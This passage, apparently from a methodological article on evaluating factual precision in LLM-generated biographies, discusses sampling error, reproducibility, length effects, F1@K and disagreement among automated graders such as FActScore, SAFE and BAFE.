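| 157 people, 5 draws each | 785 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| 157 people, any number of draws | – | at least 3.8 | at least 2.3 |
| 314 people, 1 draw each | 314 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 785 people, 1 draw each | 785 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

For the same total number of biographies, adding people always reduces the margin of error at least as much as drawing more biographies per person. A benchmark builder with a limited grading budget who wants to estimate a model's average precision should therefore add names rather than repeat draws.

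More draws are useful when the names are fixed or the question concerns a particular person. Monperrus could use them to estimate how often a model makes errors about him, but even a thousand draws would not show how often it makes errors about other professors. More draws also help when comparing two models on the same people, because differences in fame largely cancel out and random variation between draws makes up more of the remaining variation. They also show whether an error recurs, which is why Manakul and colleagues drew 20 further passages for each name in WikiBio GPT-3.

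### When a model is no longer available

OpenAI has retired text-davinci-003, so nobody outside the company can add a person to WikiBio GPT-3, change its prompt or try another temperature. If a benchmark saves only one answer per name, nobody can find out after the model is retired how much its answers varied.

Losing a grader can do as much damage. TruthfulQA, a 2022 test of common misconceptions, originally came with a grader based on an OpenAI model that is no longer available. According to Bang and colleagues, most papers now use its multiple-choice version instead, which checks which listed answer the model assigns the highest probability. This version is a poor substitute. When Bang and colleagues examined the answers of Llama 3.1 405B, they found that more than 200 of the answers marked wrong, about a quarter of the test, could have been factually correct.

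When Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce FLAME, a 2024 method of training models to be more factual, they had to replace its retired grader with GPT-4 Turbo and its unreleased reward models with open ones. They reproduced the improvement in biographies, but their model won only 37.7% of comparisons on general helpfulness, against the published 51.2%. They acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effects of these substitutions from those of the method.

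Models with downloadable weights avoid retirement, because anyone with a copy can keep running them. *OpenFActScore* (2025) provides an open-source version of FActScore's grading program, which originally depended on InstructGPT to split the text. An open grader can score both old and new biographies, but its scores are not interchangeable with the original program's until someone has compared the two on the same texts.

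### HalluLens and regenerated questions

A fixed public test can become less useful as developers train models on it. The HalluLens benchmark, by Bang and colleagues, therefore generates new test questions for each evaluation. Its short-answer test, PreciseWikiQA, starts from 44,754 articles that Wikipedia's editors rate as good. It sorts them into ten levels of difficulty by how central each article is in Wikipedia's network of links, and picks 500 from each level. A language model then writes one question and answer from a section of each selected article. Bang and colleagues checked a sample of the answers and found 97.2% correct.

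Over three runs, the scores had an average standard deviation of less than 1.01 percentage points, and the ranking of the models did not change. That spread is close to what chance alone would produce. For a score near 50% on 5,000 independent questions, the choice of questions would give a standard deviation of about 0.7 points.

The differences between models were much larger. GPT-4o declined 4% of the questions and got 45% of the rest wrong, while Llama 3.1 405B declined 57% and got 27% of the rest wrong. New questions would be very unlikely to reverse either comparison, but could easily reorder two models half a point apart.

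HalluLens also asks models for long answers on 250 Wikipedia topics and for information about things that do not exist, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse. Its program can generate almost unlimited names like this, and any details a model gives about them are false. On average, GPT-4o treated 42% of the invented things as real and Llama 3.1 405B treated 7% as real. The same method would work with invented people, such as Varnholt, if a search confirmed that nobody had the name.

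When the questions are regenerated for each run, two laboratories no longer give their models the same ones. If their results differ by a point, they can't tell whether the models or the questions caused the difference. Bang and colleagues acknowledge that regeneration is in tension with reproducibility. Another laboratory also needs the model that writes the questions, or a replacement that writes equally difficult ones. Publishing each set of questions after its use would let others repeat that run exactly, and the next run would still use new questions.

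A biography benchmark could do the same by drawing new people from the same levels of fame and regions. FActScore's selection rules already make this possible. New names would stop a developer from gaining an advantage by training on the 683 published ones, but the developer could still gain one by training more heavily on Wikipedia biographies.

### The case for repeatable, open benchmarks

Norman and colleagues argue that hallucination tests should be open, designed with experts in the subject, and repeatable, meaning that developers can run them themselves as they build a model. Without a repeatable test, developers have to submit one version after another to a public leaderboard, and the best score may partly reflect the number of attempts. In a 2015 image-recognition contest, one team submitted 200 models to the scoring system, more than all the other entrants combined.

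They take openness to cover the questions, the code and the scores. It lets outsiders check a company's claims and share the cost of maintaining the test. They argue that the market will not provide such tests, because a company that pays for a public benchmark also helps its competitors. They answer the objection that experts are expensive by saying that expert answers cost little compared with training a model and remain usable for later models. This reply is weaker for biographies of living people, whose jobs and awards change, as Monperrus's did during his own test.

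Norman and colleagues' own case study shows that a repeatable measure can be consistently wrong. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo 64 questions on medicine and US voting procedures, then calculated 12 measures for its answers and for answers from experts. The physician's answers had a considerably worse combined hallucination score than the model's. Norman and colleagues conclude that the measures are misleading when applied to how doctors speak, since doctors make many direct statements and do not cite sources to patients. The paper's main text gives no dated version or temperature for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so another team could not closely reproduce the model's answers from it.

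Publishing a benchmark's questions makes it harder to keep models from being trained on them, which is the problem HalluLens tries to solve. Even if a company published every question and all its code, outsiders could not repeat a run on a closed model after its retirement.

### Settings needed to repeat a run

For another team to repeat a biography test as closely as possible, the report needs to state:

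- **People:** the full list of names, the rule that selected them, and any names left out afterwards.
- **Prompt:** the exact wording, including any system instructions, and whether the model could browse the web.
- **Model:** the dated version or a copy of the weights, the provider, and the dates of the requests.
- **Sampling:** the temperature, top-p value, maximum length and random seed, or a statement that the provider does not let users set them, along with the level of reasoning where there is a choice.
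- **Draws:** the number of answers per name, how the researchers combined them, and whether they repeated any failed requests.
- **Hardware and software:** for models the researchers ran themselves, the type and number of processors, the number format, the batch size and the version of the software.
- **Abstentions:** the rule for recognizing them, and their number for each model.
- **Grading:** the versions and instructions of the models that split and check the text, and the date of the knowledge source.
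- **Margin of error:** its size, and whether the calculation treats facts, draws or people as independent.
- **Text:** every answer as the model wrote it, including abstentions, so that others can grade the same biographies after the model has gone.

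## Comparing models when their answers differ in length

Even when researchers fix every setting on this list, two models can write very different amounts about the same person. In the results that Min (2023) published with the FActScore code, Alpaca 13B averaged 17 facts per biography and GPT-4 averaged 61. If models become less accurate as they write more, part of the gap between their scores comes from the difference in length.

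Suppose a model gets 95% of its first ten claims right, 85% of the next ten and 70% of the last ten. Its factual precision then depends on how many claims it makes.

| Claims written | Correct | Wrong | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 95.0 |
| 20 | 18 | 2 | 90.0 |
| 30 | 25 | 5 | 83.3 |

The model has the same factual knowledge in all three cases, but a ranking by precision would put the ten-claim biography almost 12 points ahead of the thirty-claim one, even though the longer biography contains more than twice as many correct claims.

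### GPT-4o at five lengths

Zhao and colleagues measured this effect by varying only the requested length. They gave GPT-4o the usual prompt for each of the 183 names from FActScore, plus an instruction to write around 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. They used greedy decoding and graded the biographies with their own program, BAFE.

Factual precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at about 500, so more than half of the drop came with the first 100 extra words. If the longer biographies contained the shorter ones and had as many facts per word, the second hundred words were about 90% accurate and the next three hundred about 89%. This looks more like a very accurate opening followed by a plateau than the steady decline in the example above. In a related test, 97.1% of the facts in the first sentence were correct, compared with 92.0% in the second and 90.8% in everything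 after the first.

The number of errors grows faster than the length of the text. A biography five times as long, with an error rate of 9.5% instead of 5.5%, contains between eight and nine times as many errors. Raw error counts are therefore more sensitive to length than precision is. This matters for MonperrusBench, where the longest answer was eight times the length of the shortest.

A drop of four points among 183 people is unlikely to be due to chance. If precision had a standard deviation of 10 points across people at each length, and scores at the two lengths had a correlation of 0.7 across the same people, the 95% margin of error for the difference would be about 1.1 points.

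### Why precision falls

Zhao and colleagues tested three possible causes, mainly on biographies.

Error propagation means that a false statement makes later statements more likely to be false, because the model continues from its own text. To look for it, they marked each supported fact as 0 and each unsupported fact as 1, then calculated how closely the marks of facts $k$ places apart were related. With $d_i$ for the mark of fact $i$ minus the biography's average mark, and $n$ for the number of facts, the correlation is

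$$r_k = \frac{d_1 d_{1+k} + d_2 d_{2+k} + \dots + d_{n-k} d_n}{d_1^2 + d_2^2 + \dots + d_n^2}$$

The correlation between errors in neighbouring facts was about 0.1 with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 0.18 with Llama 3.1 8B. For facts further apart it was close to zero. Zhao and colleagues call the effect weak, but if 10% of facts are false, a correlation of 0.1 means that a fact is false 19% of the time after a false one and 9% of the time after a true one. Some of the correlation may come from the grader rather than the model, since a grader that splits one invented prize into two facts records two neighbouring errors.

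They also took the first sentence of each biography, made it false, and had GPT-4o continue from there. In their example, Harrison Ford's birth date changes from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943.

| Part of the biography | Original opening (%) | False opening (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 97.08 | 82.95 |
| Second sentence | 92.01 | 91.50 |
| Everything after the first sentence | 90.79 | 91.17 |

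The planted error did not spread, but a wrong birth date affects little else in a biography. Changing Ford's profession would be a harder test, because starting with the wrong profession could lead to a whole invented career.

The long-context explanation is that a model is less accurate when it has more text to take into account. Zhao and colleagues asked for biographies in two sections and graded only the second, which was always about 200 words on the person's career. The first section, on early life or personal life, ranged from 100 to 500 words. With early life first, the precision of the career section fell from 92.50% after about 100 words to 92.26% after about 400. With personal life first, it rose from 92.49% to 92.79%. Both changes are well within the likely margin of error, but the test could also have missed an effect of up to one percentage point, a quarter of the drop they wanted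 to explain.

Their preferred explanation is facts exhaustion, in which the model uses its most reliable knowledge first and then fills the remaining space with less reliable details. To test this, they compared 400 words on one topic with 400 words divided between two. For example, one setting used two prompts, one asking for 400 words on early life and the other for 400 words on career. The other setting also used two prompts, but each asked for 200 words on each topic, in opposite orders. Both settings therefore produced the same number of words on each topic.

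GPT-4o's precision was higher when it could move on to a second topic, rising from 86.02% to 88.27% for early life and career, and from 82.49% to 85.35% for early life and personal life.

The word counts make the comparison look more even than it is. In the two-topic setting, GPT-4o wrote 200 words on early life twice, so it could repeat the same well-known facts, whereas in the single-topic setting it had to write 400 words in a single text. The result is still evidence for exhaustion, because it shows that long texts on a narrow subject contain more errors, but repeated facts may account for much of the gap.

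Some of the texts contain padding. Asked for 400 words on the early life of the actor Doug Sheehan, GPT-4o described the "vibrant and culturally rich environment" of Southern California. In another example, a 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru wrongly says that he became chief justice of a state high court in 2009, although the 100-word version gave the date as February 2010. This error fits the explanation less well, because the model changed a date it had already given instead of adding a lesser-known fact.

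### How far the result extends beyond GPT-4o

The drop in precision is well supported for GPT-4o, but its cause is less certain, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot directly observe how a model uses up its knowledge. They tested other models only for the correlation between neighbouring errors. The length curve, the planted errors, the two-section biographies and the topic comparison all come from one version of GPT-4o, released in August 2024. A weaker model might run out of reliable facts within the first hundred words, and a stronger one might still have some after five hundred. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that their findings may not apply to other models.

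Experiments on other kinds of text have found stronger error propagation. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, tested more than 50 models on tasks that have one exact, long answer. When 15% of a model's earlier items were wrong, only about half of its later ones were right. Differences in difficulty between problems could explain this, so they also took a task that replaces each letter of a DNA sequence with its complement, corrupted or corrected earlier letters in the model's answer, and had it generate a later letter again. Corrupting earlier letters made the new letter less accurate, and correcting them improved accuracy by a smaller amount.

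Amit and colleagues also found that accuracy fell as the answer grew, even when the share of earlier errors stayed the same, but 95% of this drop came within the first 67 items. The early drop and later plateau resemble the pattern in GPT-4o's biographies, but the cause must be different, because a model can't run out of facts when its task is to replace A with T.

These results do not necessarily conflict with the planted-error test. Zhao and colleagues made one sentence false in biographies that were otherwise about 90% accurate, whereas Amit and colleagues varied the share of errors much more widely. A wrong letter may also mislead a model about the rule it should follow, while a wrong birth date gives it no information about a person's career. Errors could still spread in biographies that are mostly wrong, such as a small model's answers about little-known people. Planting errors in five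 or ten sentences instead of one would test this.

*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) reports that nearly all the models tested were more accurate when they answered factual questions separately than when one prompt combined several. In the combined answers, accuracy fell for requests later in the prompt and after runs of errors. Because the prompt determined which facts to give and in what order, the models could not start with the facts they knew best, so the decline later in the prompt is unlikely to come from running out of well-known facts. The decline after runs of errors is harder to interpret, since an obscure subject would also produce such runs.

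In fiction, the error rate may not rise with length. *Lost in Stories* (2026) found that the number of contradictions in long generated stories grew roughly in proportion to length, so the number per page stayed about the same. Models that write less can therefore look more consistent while leaving their plots unfinished. A story needs few facts about the real world, so this result is compatible with models exhausting the facts they know when they write biographies.

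### Four ways to match length

The most direct method is to ask every model for the same number of words. This is easy to do, but models differ in how well they follow the instruction, and Zhao and colleagues warn that weaker ones may not follow it. A word count also does not fix the number of claims, because one model may state 40 facts in the space where another states 20. More importantly, the instruction prevents the model from determining the length of its own answer. A model that would have written two accurate sentences about Ilse Varnholt has to invent or pad if the prompt asks for 500 words.

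Cutting each answer after its first $k$ claims needs no new text, so it also works for retired models. In the example at the start of this section, the thirty-claim biography would score 95% on its first ten claims, the same as the short one. But this discards the part of the text that contains most of the errors. The first ten claims may also cover different things, because models start long biographies differently from short ones. GPT-4o's 100-word text on Kakru moves quickly to his time as chief justice, while the 200-word text first describes his law degree and legal practice.

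Researchers can instead compare models only on people about whom they make similar numbers of claims. This keeps each answer whole, but the remaining people may not represent the full set. Suppose one model makes ten claims about everyone, while another makes thirty about famous people and ten about little-known ones. Only the little-known people would remain in the comparison.

Regression keeps all the answers. It estimates how precision changes with length, then adjusts each model's score to a common length. GPT-4o's precision fell by an average of one point per 100 words between 100 and 500 words. At that rate, a model that scores 93% at 150 words and one that scores 91% at 350 words would have equal adjusted scores.

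The slope of precision against length can be badly wrong if it comes from comparing different people. If a model writes 30 claims per biography of a famous person with 90% precision, and 10 per biography of a little-known person with 60%, a regression across all the biographies gives a rise of 1.5 points per claim. Yet making any one of those biographies longer would probably lower its precision. Requesting several lengths for the same person avoids this problem but multiplies the amount of grading. A straight line may also fit poorly. It would put GPT-4o at 93.5% for 200 words, compared with the measured 92.2%. And if one model always writes around 17 facts per answer and another around 61, there are no answers of similar length to check the adjustment against.

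### FActScore's penalty for short answers

FActScore's program has a built-in correction, but only for very short answers. In the code, it multiplies a biography's precision by

$$\text{penalty} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } n > \gamma \\ e^{\,1-\gamma/n} & \text{if } n \le \gamma \end{cases}$$

where $n$ is the number of facts and $\gamma$ is 10 unless the user changes it. At exactly ten facts the second line also gives 1, so the score starts to fall at nine.

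| Facts in the biography | Highest possible score (%) |
|---|---|
| 10 or more | 100 |
| 9 | 89 |
| 8 | 78 |
| 5 | 37 |
| 3 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 |

The penalty stops a model from getting a perfect score with one safe sentence. It doesn't adjust for the difference between ten claims and thirty, so the short answer in the example keeps its 95%. Ten claims take up roughly two sentences, and Min expects the penalty to leave the ranking unchanged unless a model's answers are consistently too short.

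The penalty can still cause a mismatch with published scores, because the program applies it by default but Min's script for reproducing the paper's results on the 12 models does not. To compare a new model with those results, a researcher needs the unpenalized score, which the program returns separately.

### F1@K

Wei and colleagues proposed a broader correction, F1@K, in the 2024 paper that introduced LongFact. It rewards an answer for containing enough correct claims as well as for avoiding false ones. Measuring how much a biography leaves out would normally require a list of everything it should contain. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) explains that Wei and colleagues avoid this by choosing a number $K$ of correct claims that a reader wants.

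With $S$ for the number of supported claims and $N$ for the total number of claims,

$$P = \frac{S}{N} \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right) \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P + R_K}$$

$P$ is factual precision and $R_K$ is the share of the wanted claims that the answer supplies. An answer with no supported claims scores 0. When the answer has at most $K$ supported claims, the formula simplifies to $2S/(N+K)$.

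At $K = 10$, the ten-claim biography has a precision of 0.95 and an $R_K$ of 9.5/10 = 0.95, so its F1@K is 0.95. The thirty-claim biography has more than ten correct claims, so its $R_K$ is 1. Its precision is 0.833, so its F1@K is 0.91.

| Claims written | K = 10 | K = 11 | K = 20 | K = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.950 | 0.905 | 0.633 | 0.543 |
| 20 | 0.947 | 0.947 | 0.900 | 0.800 |
| 30 | 0.909 | 0.909 | 0.909 | 0.909 |

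At $K = 25$ the long biography scores higher, 0.91 to 0.54. The shortest and longest answers already switch order between $K = 10$ and $K = 11$, so a researcher can change which of them scores higher by changing $K$ by one.

*VERISCORE* (2024) sets $K$ to the median number of claims in all the models' answers to the same kind of prompt, instead of using a number picked by hand. Each model's score therefore depends on which other models are tested. If three models write 10, 20 and 30 claims, the median is 20 and the longest answers score highest. Adding two more models that write 10 claims each lowers the median to 10, and the shortest answers then score highest, although no answer has changed. Scores from two studies are comparable only if both used the same $K$.

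*Precise Information Control* gives the model a list of claims to include, so $K$ has a natural value, which is the length of the list. When a model writes a biography from a name alone, there is no such list to determine $K$.

F1@K also treats abstentions differently from FActScore. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates F1@K for each answer and then averages the scores, as *VERISCORE* does. An abstention contains no supported claims, so it scores 0 if included in the average, whereas FActScore excludes it. A model that declines to write about unknown people can therefore rank high on FActScore and low on F1@K.

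Finally, F1@K counts the correct claims in an answer but doesn't account for which facts they cover. A biography of Varnholt with 25 correct details about her school would get full credit even if it never mentioned marine biology. *Beyond Precision* (2026) addresses this by turning passages from an outside source into a list of facts and checking which ones the answer covers, giving more credit for important facts. It tests the method on several sets of prompts, including FActScore's biographies. The result no longer depends on an arbitrary $K$, but it does depend on the passages and on someone's judgement of importance.

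### When precision and correct claims disagree

Training experiments show why benchmarks should report the number of correct claims alongside precision. *Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of training Qwen-3.5-4B, a small open model, to show more factual knowledge in Hindi. Both used the probability the model gives a statement after a line calling it true and the probability it gives the same statement after a line calling it false. One method trained the model to make both probabilities for a Hindi statement resemble those for its English translation. The other matched only the difference between the two probabilities. Each training run used true and false statements on one topic, such as animals or cities.

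They then asked for one-paragraph Hindi biographies of 50 people from FActScore's lists and had GPT-5.6 Luna split the biographies into claims and grade them. The F1@K columns are approximate because they are calculated from the average claim counts.

| Training | Precision (%) | Claims per person | Correct claims per person | F1@10 | F1@25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 11.72 | 3.22 | 0.30 | 0.175 |
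| Full matching, animals | 33.6 | 8.34 | 2.80 | 0.31 | 0.168 |
| Full matching, cities | 33.7 | 3.38 | 1.14 | 0.17 | 0.080 |
| Full matching, companies | 33.6 | 12.16 | 4.08 | 0.37 | 0.220 |
| Gap matching, animals | 37.0 | 13.12 | 4.86 | 0.42 | 0.255 |

Full matching on animals raised precision from 27.5% to 33.6%, but correct claims per person fell from 3.22 to 2.80. The three full-matching runs in the table have almost the same precision, so precision alone doesn't show that the run trained on companies gave more than three times as many correct claims as the one trained on cities.

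The animals run removed a net 3.38 claims per person, of which only 0.42 were correct, so the loss of correct claims does not by itself make the run a failure. Someone who considers a false claim as harmful as a correct one is useful would prefer the trained model, but someone who intends to check every claim might prefer the original because it supplies more correct ones. F1@K reflects the same choice, since the trained model is ahead at $K = 10$ and behind at $K = 25$. If every biography had the average number of claims, FActScore's penalty would reduce 33.6% to 27.5%, cancelling the gain almost exactly.

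With only 50 people, the gain is also uncertain. If precision varied between people with a standard deviation of 25 points and the two models' scores correlated at 0.7, the margin of error would be about 5.4 points, slightly less than the 6.1-point gain. The averages over all six training topics are more informative. Full matching and gap matching reached nearly the same precision (32.4% and 32.9%), but gap matching produced a third more correct claims per person (3.59 compared with 2.69). Srey and colleagues report all three figures and prefer gap matching because it keeps more of the content.

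Gong and colleagues plot precision against the number of facts, so readers can see whether a method improves the trade-off between them or only exchanges one for the other. To make training examples, they took a model's own biographies and deleted the facts it was least confident about until the rest met a target. When they asked the trained Mistral model for fully certain information, 23.6% of its biographies contained only supported facts, compared with none for the untrained model. At the same precision, the trained model gave only slightly more facts, so much of the improvement came from writing less. Their count of facts includes false ones, so a model can seem more informative by inventing more. Counting only correct facts would prevent this.

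Prompting alone did not have this effect. When the untrained model was told to include only information it was 90% confident in, 3.8% of its biographies reached 90% precision, compared with 5.5% without the instruction. These percentages represent about 7 and 10 people out of 183, so the instruction may have had no effect.

The average number of claims per biography can hide how a model meets a strict reliability target. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* compares two ways of making Llama 3.3 70B's biographies more reliable. An older method deletes doubtful claims from every biography, while the new one selects whole drafts that score well enough and abstains if none does. At the same target, the share of correct claims was similar. Under strict targets, however, the older method cut many biographies heavily, while the new one kept full-length texts about easier subjects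 and more often declined the harder ones. A model judge preferred the new method's biographies when abstentions were excluded, but preferred the older method's output when they counted. Researchers should therefore state whether their average number of claims includes abstentions as zero.

### When a difference in length is real

Matching answer lengths is appropriate when they differ because of something the comparison isn't meant to measure, such as a token limit, a prompt that only one model received or a provider's preference for short replies. It can remove a real difference between models when length reflects how much a model has learned or how reliably it stops at an appropriate point.

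In the table below, models A and B have the accuracy from the first example: 95%, 85% and 70% for successive groups of ten claims. A stops after ten claims and B writes thirty. Model C also writes thirty, but its accuracy drops less, from 95% to 90% and then 85%.

| Model | Precision at its own length (%) | Precision on the first ten claims (%) | Precision when asked for thirty claims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
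| A | 95.0 | 95.0 | 83.3 |
| B | 83.3 | 95.0 | 83.3 |
| C | 90.0 | 95.0 | 90.0 |

Cutting the answers to ten claims makes all three models look equal, which hides C's greater knowledge. Asking each model for thirty claims shows that C knows more, but makes A and B look equal. This correctly reflects what A and B know, but not how many false statements readers will see, because in normal use A produces 0.5 per biography and B produces 5.

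Whether a model deserves credit for shorter answers depends on why it stops. If it writes ten claims about everyone, the length is probably a matter of style. If it writes thirty about a head of state and five about a minor footballer, it may be stopping when its reliable knowledge runs out, and a fixed word count would prevent that useful behavior. Researchers can look for this pattern in existing answers by comparing the number of claims at each level of fame. They can also ask the model to continue and check whether the extra claims are less accurate.

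The same distinction applies to training. Training on animals made Qwen's Hindi biographies shorter, so matching their length would remove part of the training's effect. Matching would still help explain the gain in accuracy. If 33.6% of the first eight claims in the untrained model's biographies were already correct, the training may only have taught the model to stop earlier, but if 27.5% were correct, the trained model was making more accurate claims.

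## Grading the same biographies again with other graders and sources

Even when answers are matched in length, their scores can differ because of the grading. To measure this effect, researchers can keep the text fixed and change the model that judges the facts, the source it consults or the way it splits the sentences. Any change in the score then comes from the grading alone.

### Ten models under three graders

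*OpenFActScore* regrades biographies from ten of the 12 models in Min and colleagues' larger test. It uses only open models. Olmo splits the text into atomic facts, and Gemma checks each fact against passages from Wikipedia. The table compares seven of its scores with the two sets that Min and colleagues published, one from grader A (ChatGPT with passages) and one from grader B (LLaMA with passages and the masking check).

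| Model | Grader A | Grader B | Olmo and Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.1 | 59.9 | 50.1 |
| ChatGPT | 71.6 | 60.4 | 46.5 |
| Alpaca 65B | 55.6 | 46.3 | 37.1 |
| InstructGPT | 52.8 | 41.7 | 35.9 |
| Alpaca 13B | 47.7 | 40.3 | 30.0 |
| Vicuna 7B | 38.9 | 36.9 | 29.1 |
| StableLM 7B | 17.3 | 16.3 | 9.2 |

GPT-4's factual precision is 73% or 50%, depending on which grader scores the same text. Yet the open program's scores correlate at more than 0.99 with those of both older graders.

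These two results are compatible because a correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, whatever the line's slope or starting point. A grader that halved every score would correlate perfectly with the original. Here, multiplying grader A's scores by 0.69 and subtracting 1 gives the open program's scores to within 3.3 points for all ten models.

Scores from different graders therefore can't go in the same ranking. A researcher who graded GPT-4 with the open program and compared the result with Min's published scores from grader A would place GPT-4 (50.1) below Alpaca 65B (55.6).

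A high correlation also doesn't guarantee the same order. The ten models range from very weak to strong, which keeps the correlation high even if graders disagree about the order of models with similar scores. *OpenFActScore* states that the ranking stays the same under its program. This is true compared with grader A's ranking, but grader B puts ChatGPT ahead of GPT-4. The ten models also don't include Vicuna 13B and Alpaca 7B, which were involved in the other two disagreements between graders A and B, so the comparison could not show whether the open program resolves them.

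### Changing only the judge

The open program changes both how biographies are split into facts and how those facts are judged. To test the judging alone, the researchers gave four open models the facts that people had already extracted from the human-graded biographies.

| Judge | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| Llama 3.1 | 45.3 | 56.7 | 62.5 |
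| Gemma | 48.8 | 60.0 | 67.3 |
| Qwen | 42.8 | 49.7 | 52.6 |
| Olmo | 67.1 | 78.4 | 82.4 |

The scores for ChatGPT's biographies differ by almost 29 points between the strictest and the most lenient judge, although all four had the same list of facts. Qwen was almost exactly right about InstructGPT and 19 points too low for PerplexityAI, so a judge that does well on one system can still fail on another. Olmo was too lenient with all three systems. (The paper's text describes its errors as going in both directions, but the table of results does not.)

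All four model judges ranked the three widely spaced systems in the same order as the human annotators did, but with smaller gaps between them. PerplexityAI led ChatGPT by 13.2 points in the annotators' grades and by 2.9 to 7.3 points in the models' grades.

Gemma's score for ChatGPT was within two points of the human one, so the 46.5% in the larger test looks too low. The 500 other people in that test are unlikely to be harder subjects, because grader A gave ChatGPT a higher score on them (71.6%) than on the original 183 (65.1%). A more likely cause is the way Olmo splits the biographies into facts. The researchers chose Olmo partly because its facts were close in meaning to the human ones, with an average similarity of 0.864, where 1 is a perfect match. But this measure compares each machine-written fact with its closest human counterpart, so it doesn't penalize a program for repeating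 a fact. Having Gemma judge Olmo's facts about the original 183 people would show how much the splitting matters.

### How a true fact becomes an error

FActScore's program uses only one Wikipedia page per person, so it rejected the true statement about the director of *The Devil's Advocate* in Lanny Flaherty's biography. Splitting sentences into separate facts can cause a similar error. If the sentence about the film becomes "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", a grader given only this fact can't identify the film to look up.

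SAFE, the grader that Wei and colleagues introduced with LongFact in 2024, addresses both problems:

1. A language model splits the answer into atomic facts.
2. It rewrites each fact so that it makes sense alone, for example by adding the film's title.
3. It discards facts that are irrelevant to the prompt.
4. It writes a Google query and reads the results, by default five times for each fact.
5. It decides whether the results support the fact.

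Bang and colleagues note that the original version used GPT-3.5 Turbo as the language model.

Zhao and colleagues built BAFE, the grader from their length experiments, as a cheaper alternative. It first has LLaMA compare each fact with a Wikipedia page and accepts the fact if the page supports it. Only the remaining facts go to GPT-4o mini, which rewrites each one so that it makes sense on its own and checks it against the top five results of a single Google search. BAFE has no relevance check.

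Three students with full internet access each labelled 786 facts from 18 biographies by GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B. The three graders were compared with the students' majority label for each fact. The costs and times are averages per biography.

| Grader | Evidence | Agreement with people (%) | Cost ($) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | One Wikipedia page | 69.97 | 0.02 | 0.7 |
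| SAFE | Five Google searches per fact | 84.48 | 0.49 | 28.7 |
| BAFE | Wikipedia page, then one Google search if needed | 89.31 | 0.07 | 7.2 |

At these rates, SAFE would take ten days and cost about $250 to grade 500 biographies one after another. BAFE would take two and a half days and cost about $34.

A plain agreement rate is a poor way to choose a grader, because a grader that accepts every fact can score well without finding any errors. The students were unanimous on 685 of the 786 facts, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two people) of 0.77. Together, these figures imply that they marked about 76% of the facts as supported. A grader that accepted every fact would therefore have agreed with them about 76% of the time, more often than FActScore's program did.

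Zhao and colleagues attribute most of FActScore's disagreements to its narrow source. If every disagreement were a true claim that the program rejected, it would have reported a factual precision of about 46% for biographies whose real precision was 76%. Some disagreements were probably false claims that it accepted, so the actual error is likely smaller.

Pairs of students agreed on about 91% of the facts on average, so BAFE's 89% leaves little room for improvement on these labels. When Zhao and colleagues reviewed 50 of the disagreements between students, they traced only 24% to mistakes. Most of the rest were matters of interpretation. For example, *City of Men* is the title of both a television series and a film, and defending Egypt against invaders may or may not count as establishing its stability.

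BAFE's lead over SAFE is less certain. It amounts to 38 facts from only 18 biographies, and BAFE's developers ran the test. They also told the students to use sources such as Wikipedia and Google results, the two sources BAFE consults. A test by another team, with new biographies, would be better evidence.

Their examples do show how more searching can make a grader worse. SAFE rejected the statement that the actor Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays because it read only the short extracts in Google's results, while his Wikipedia page describes his stage work over several paragraphs. It also misjudged a statement that the film *City of God* had four Academy Award nominations. Its searches kept returning the same extract, with "75 wins & 50 nominations" just before a mention of the Academy Awards, and SAFE took 50 to be the number of Oscar nominations.

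BAFE's web search can turn a rejection into an acceptance but never the reverse, so if LLaMA wrongly accepts a fact at the first step, no later step corrects it. The search can therefore raise a model's score above what the Wikipedia step alone would give, but it can't lower it.

A live search also makes a result harder to repeat, because the web changes. Bang and colleagues consider live search good for testing whether statements are true today, but a fixed source better for testing whether a model departs from its training data. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced SAFE's Google searches with Wikipedia searches to save money, and reports that this made little difference. Its counts correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 for supported facts and 0.82 for unsupported facts. As with the three graders of GPT-4, these correlations don't show that the counts were equal. They also come from texts about objects,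 and the weaker one is for unsupported facts, which a hallucination benchmark needs to find.

### 1,532 philosophers and an incomplete database

Databases are easier to search automatically than web pages but can have larger gaps. In *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Boudourides (2026) gave GPT-4.1 mini the names of 1,532 philosophers born between 1800 and 1850 and asked for six details about each. The model filled in fields instead of writing biographies, and could leave a field empty if it had no answer.

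Boudourides compared each value with the philosopher's Wikidata record and checked any mismatch against DBpedia. A value that matched neither database counted as a hallucination. The last column of the table is calculated from the published precision and recall for the 1,527 philosophers in the final comparison.

| Field | Values from the model | Matched by neither database (%) | Values in Wikidata (approximate) |
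|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | 1,204 | 40.4 | 1,200 |
| Date of death | 1,076 | 73.1 | 1,520 |
| Date of birth | 1,085 | 73.3 | 1,530 |
| Place of birth | 1,134 | 80.3 | 1,270 |
| Field of work | 1,930 | 80.3 | 1,100 |
| Influences | 424 | 89.6 | 330 |

Gaps in Wikidata probably explain much of the 89.6% for influences. Wikidata lists only about 330 influences for all 1,527 philosophers, so at least three quarters of them have none. It lists none for Kuno Fischer, so when the model named Hegel and Kant, both answers counted against the model. For Carl Stumpf, Wikidata lists Bernard Bolzano, and the model named Franz Brentano. Brentano was Stumpf's teacher, so the model's answer is reasonable and the database is incomplete.

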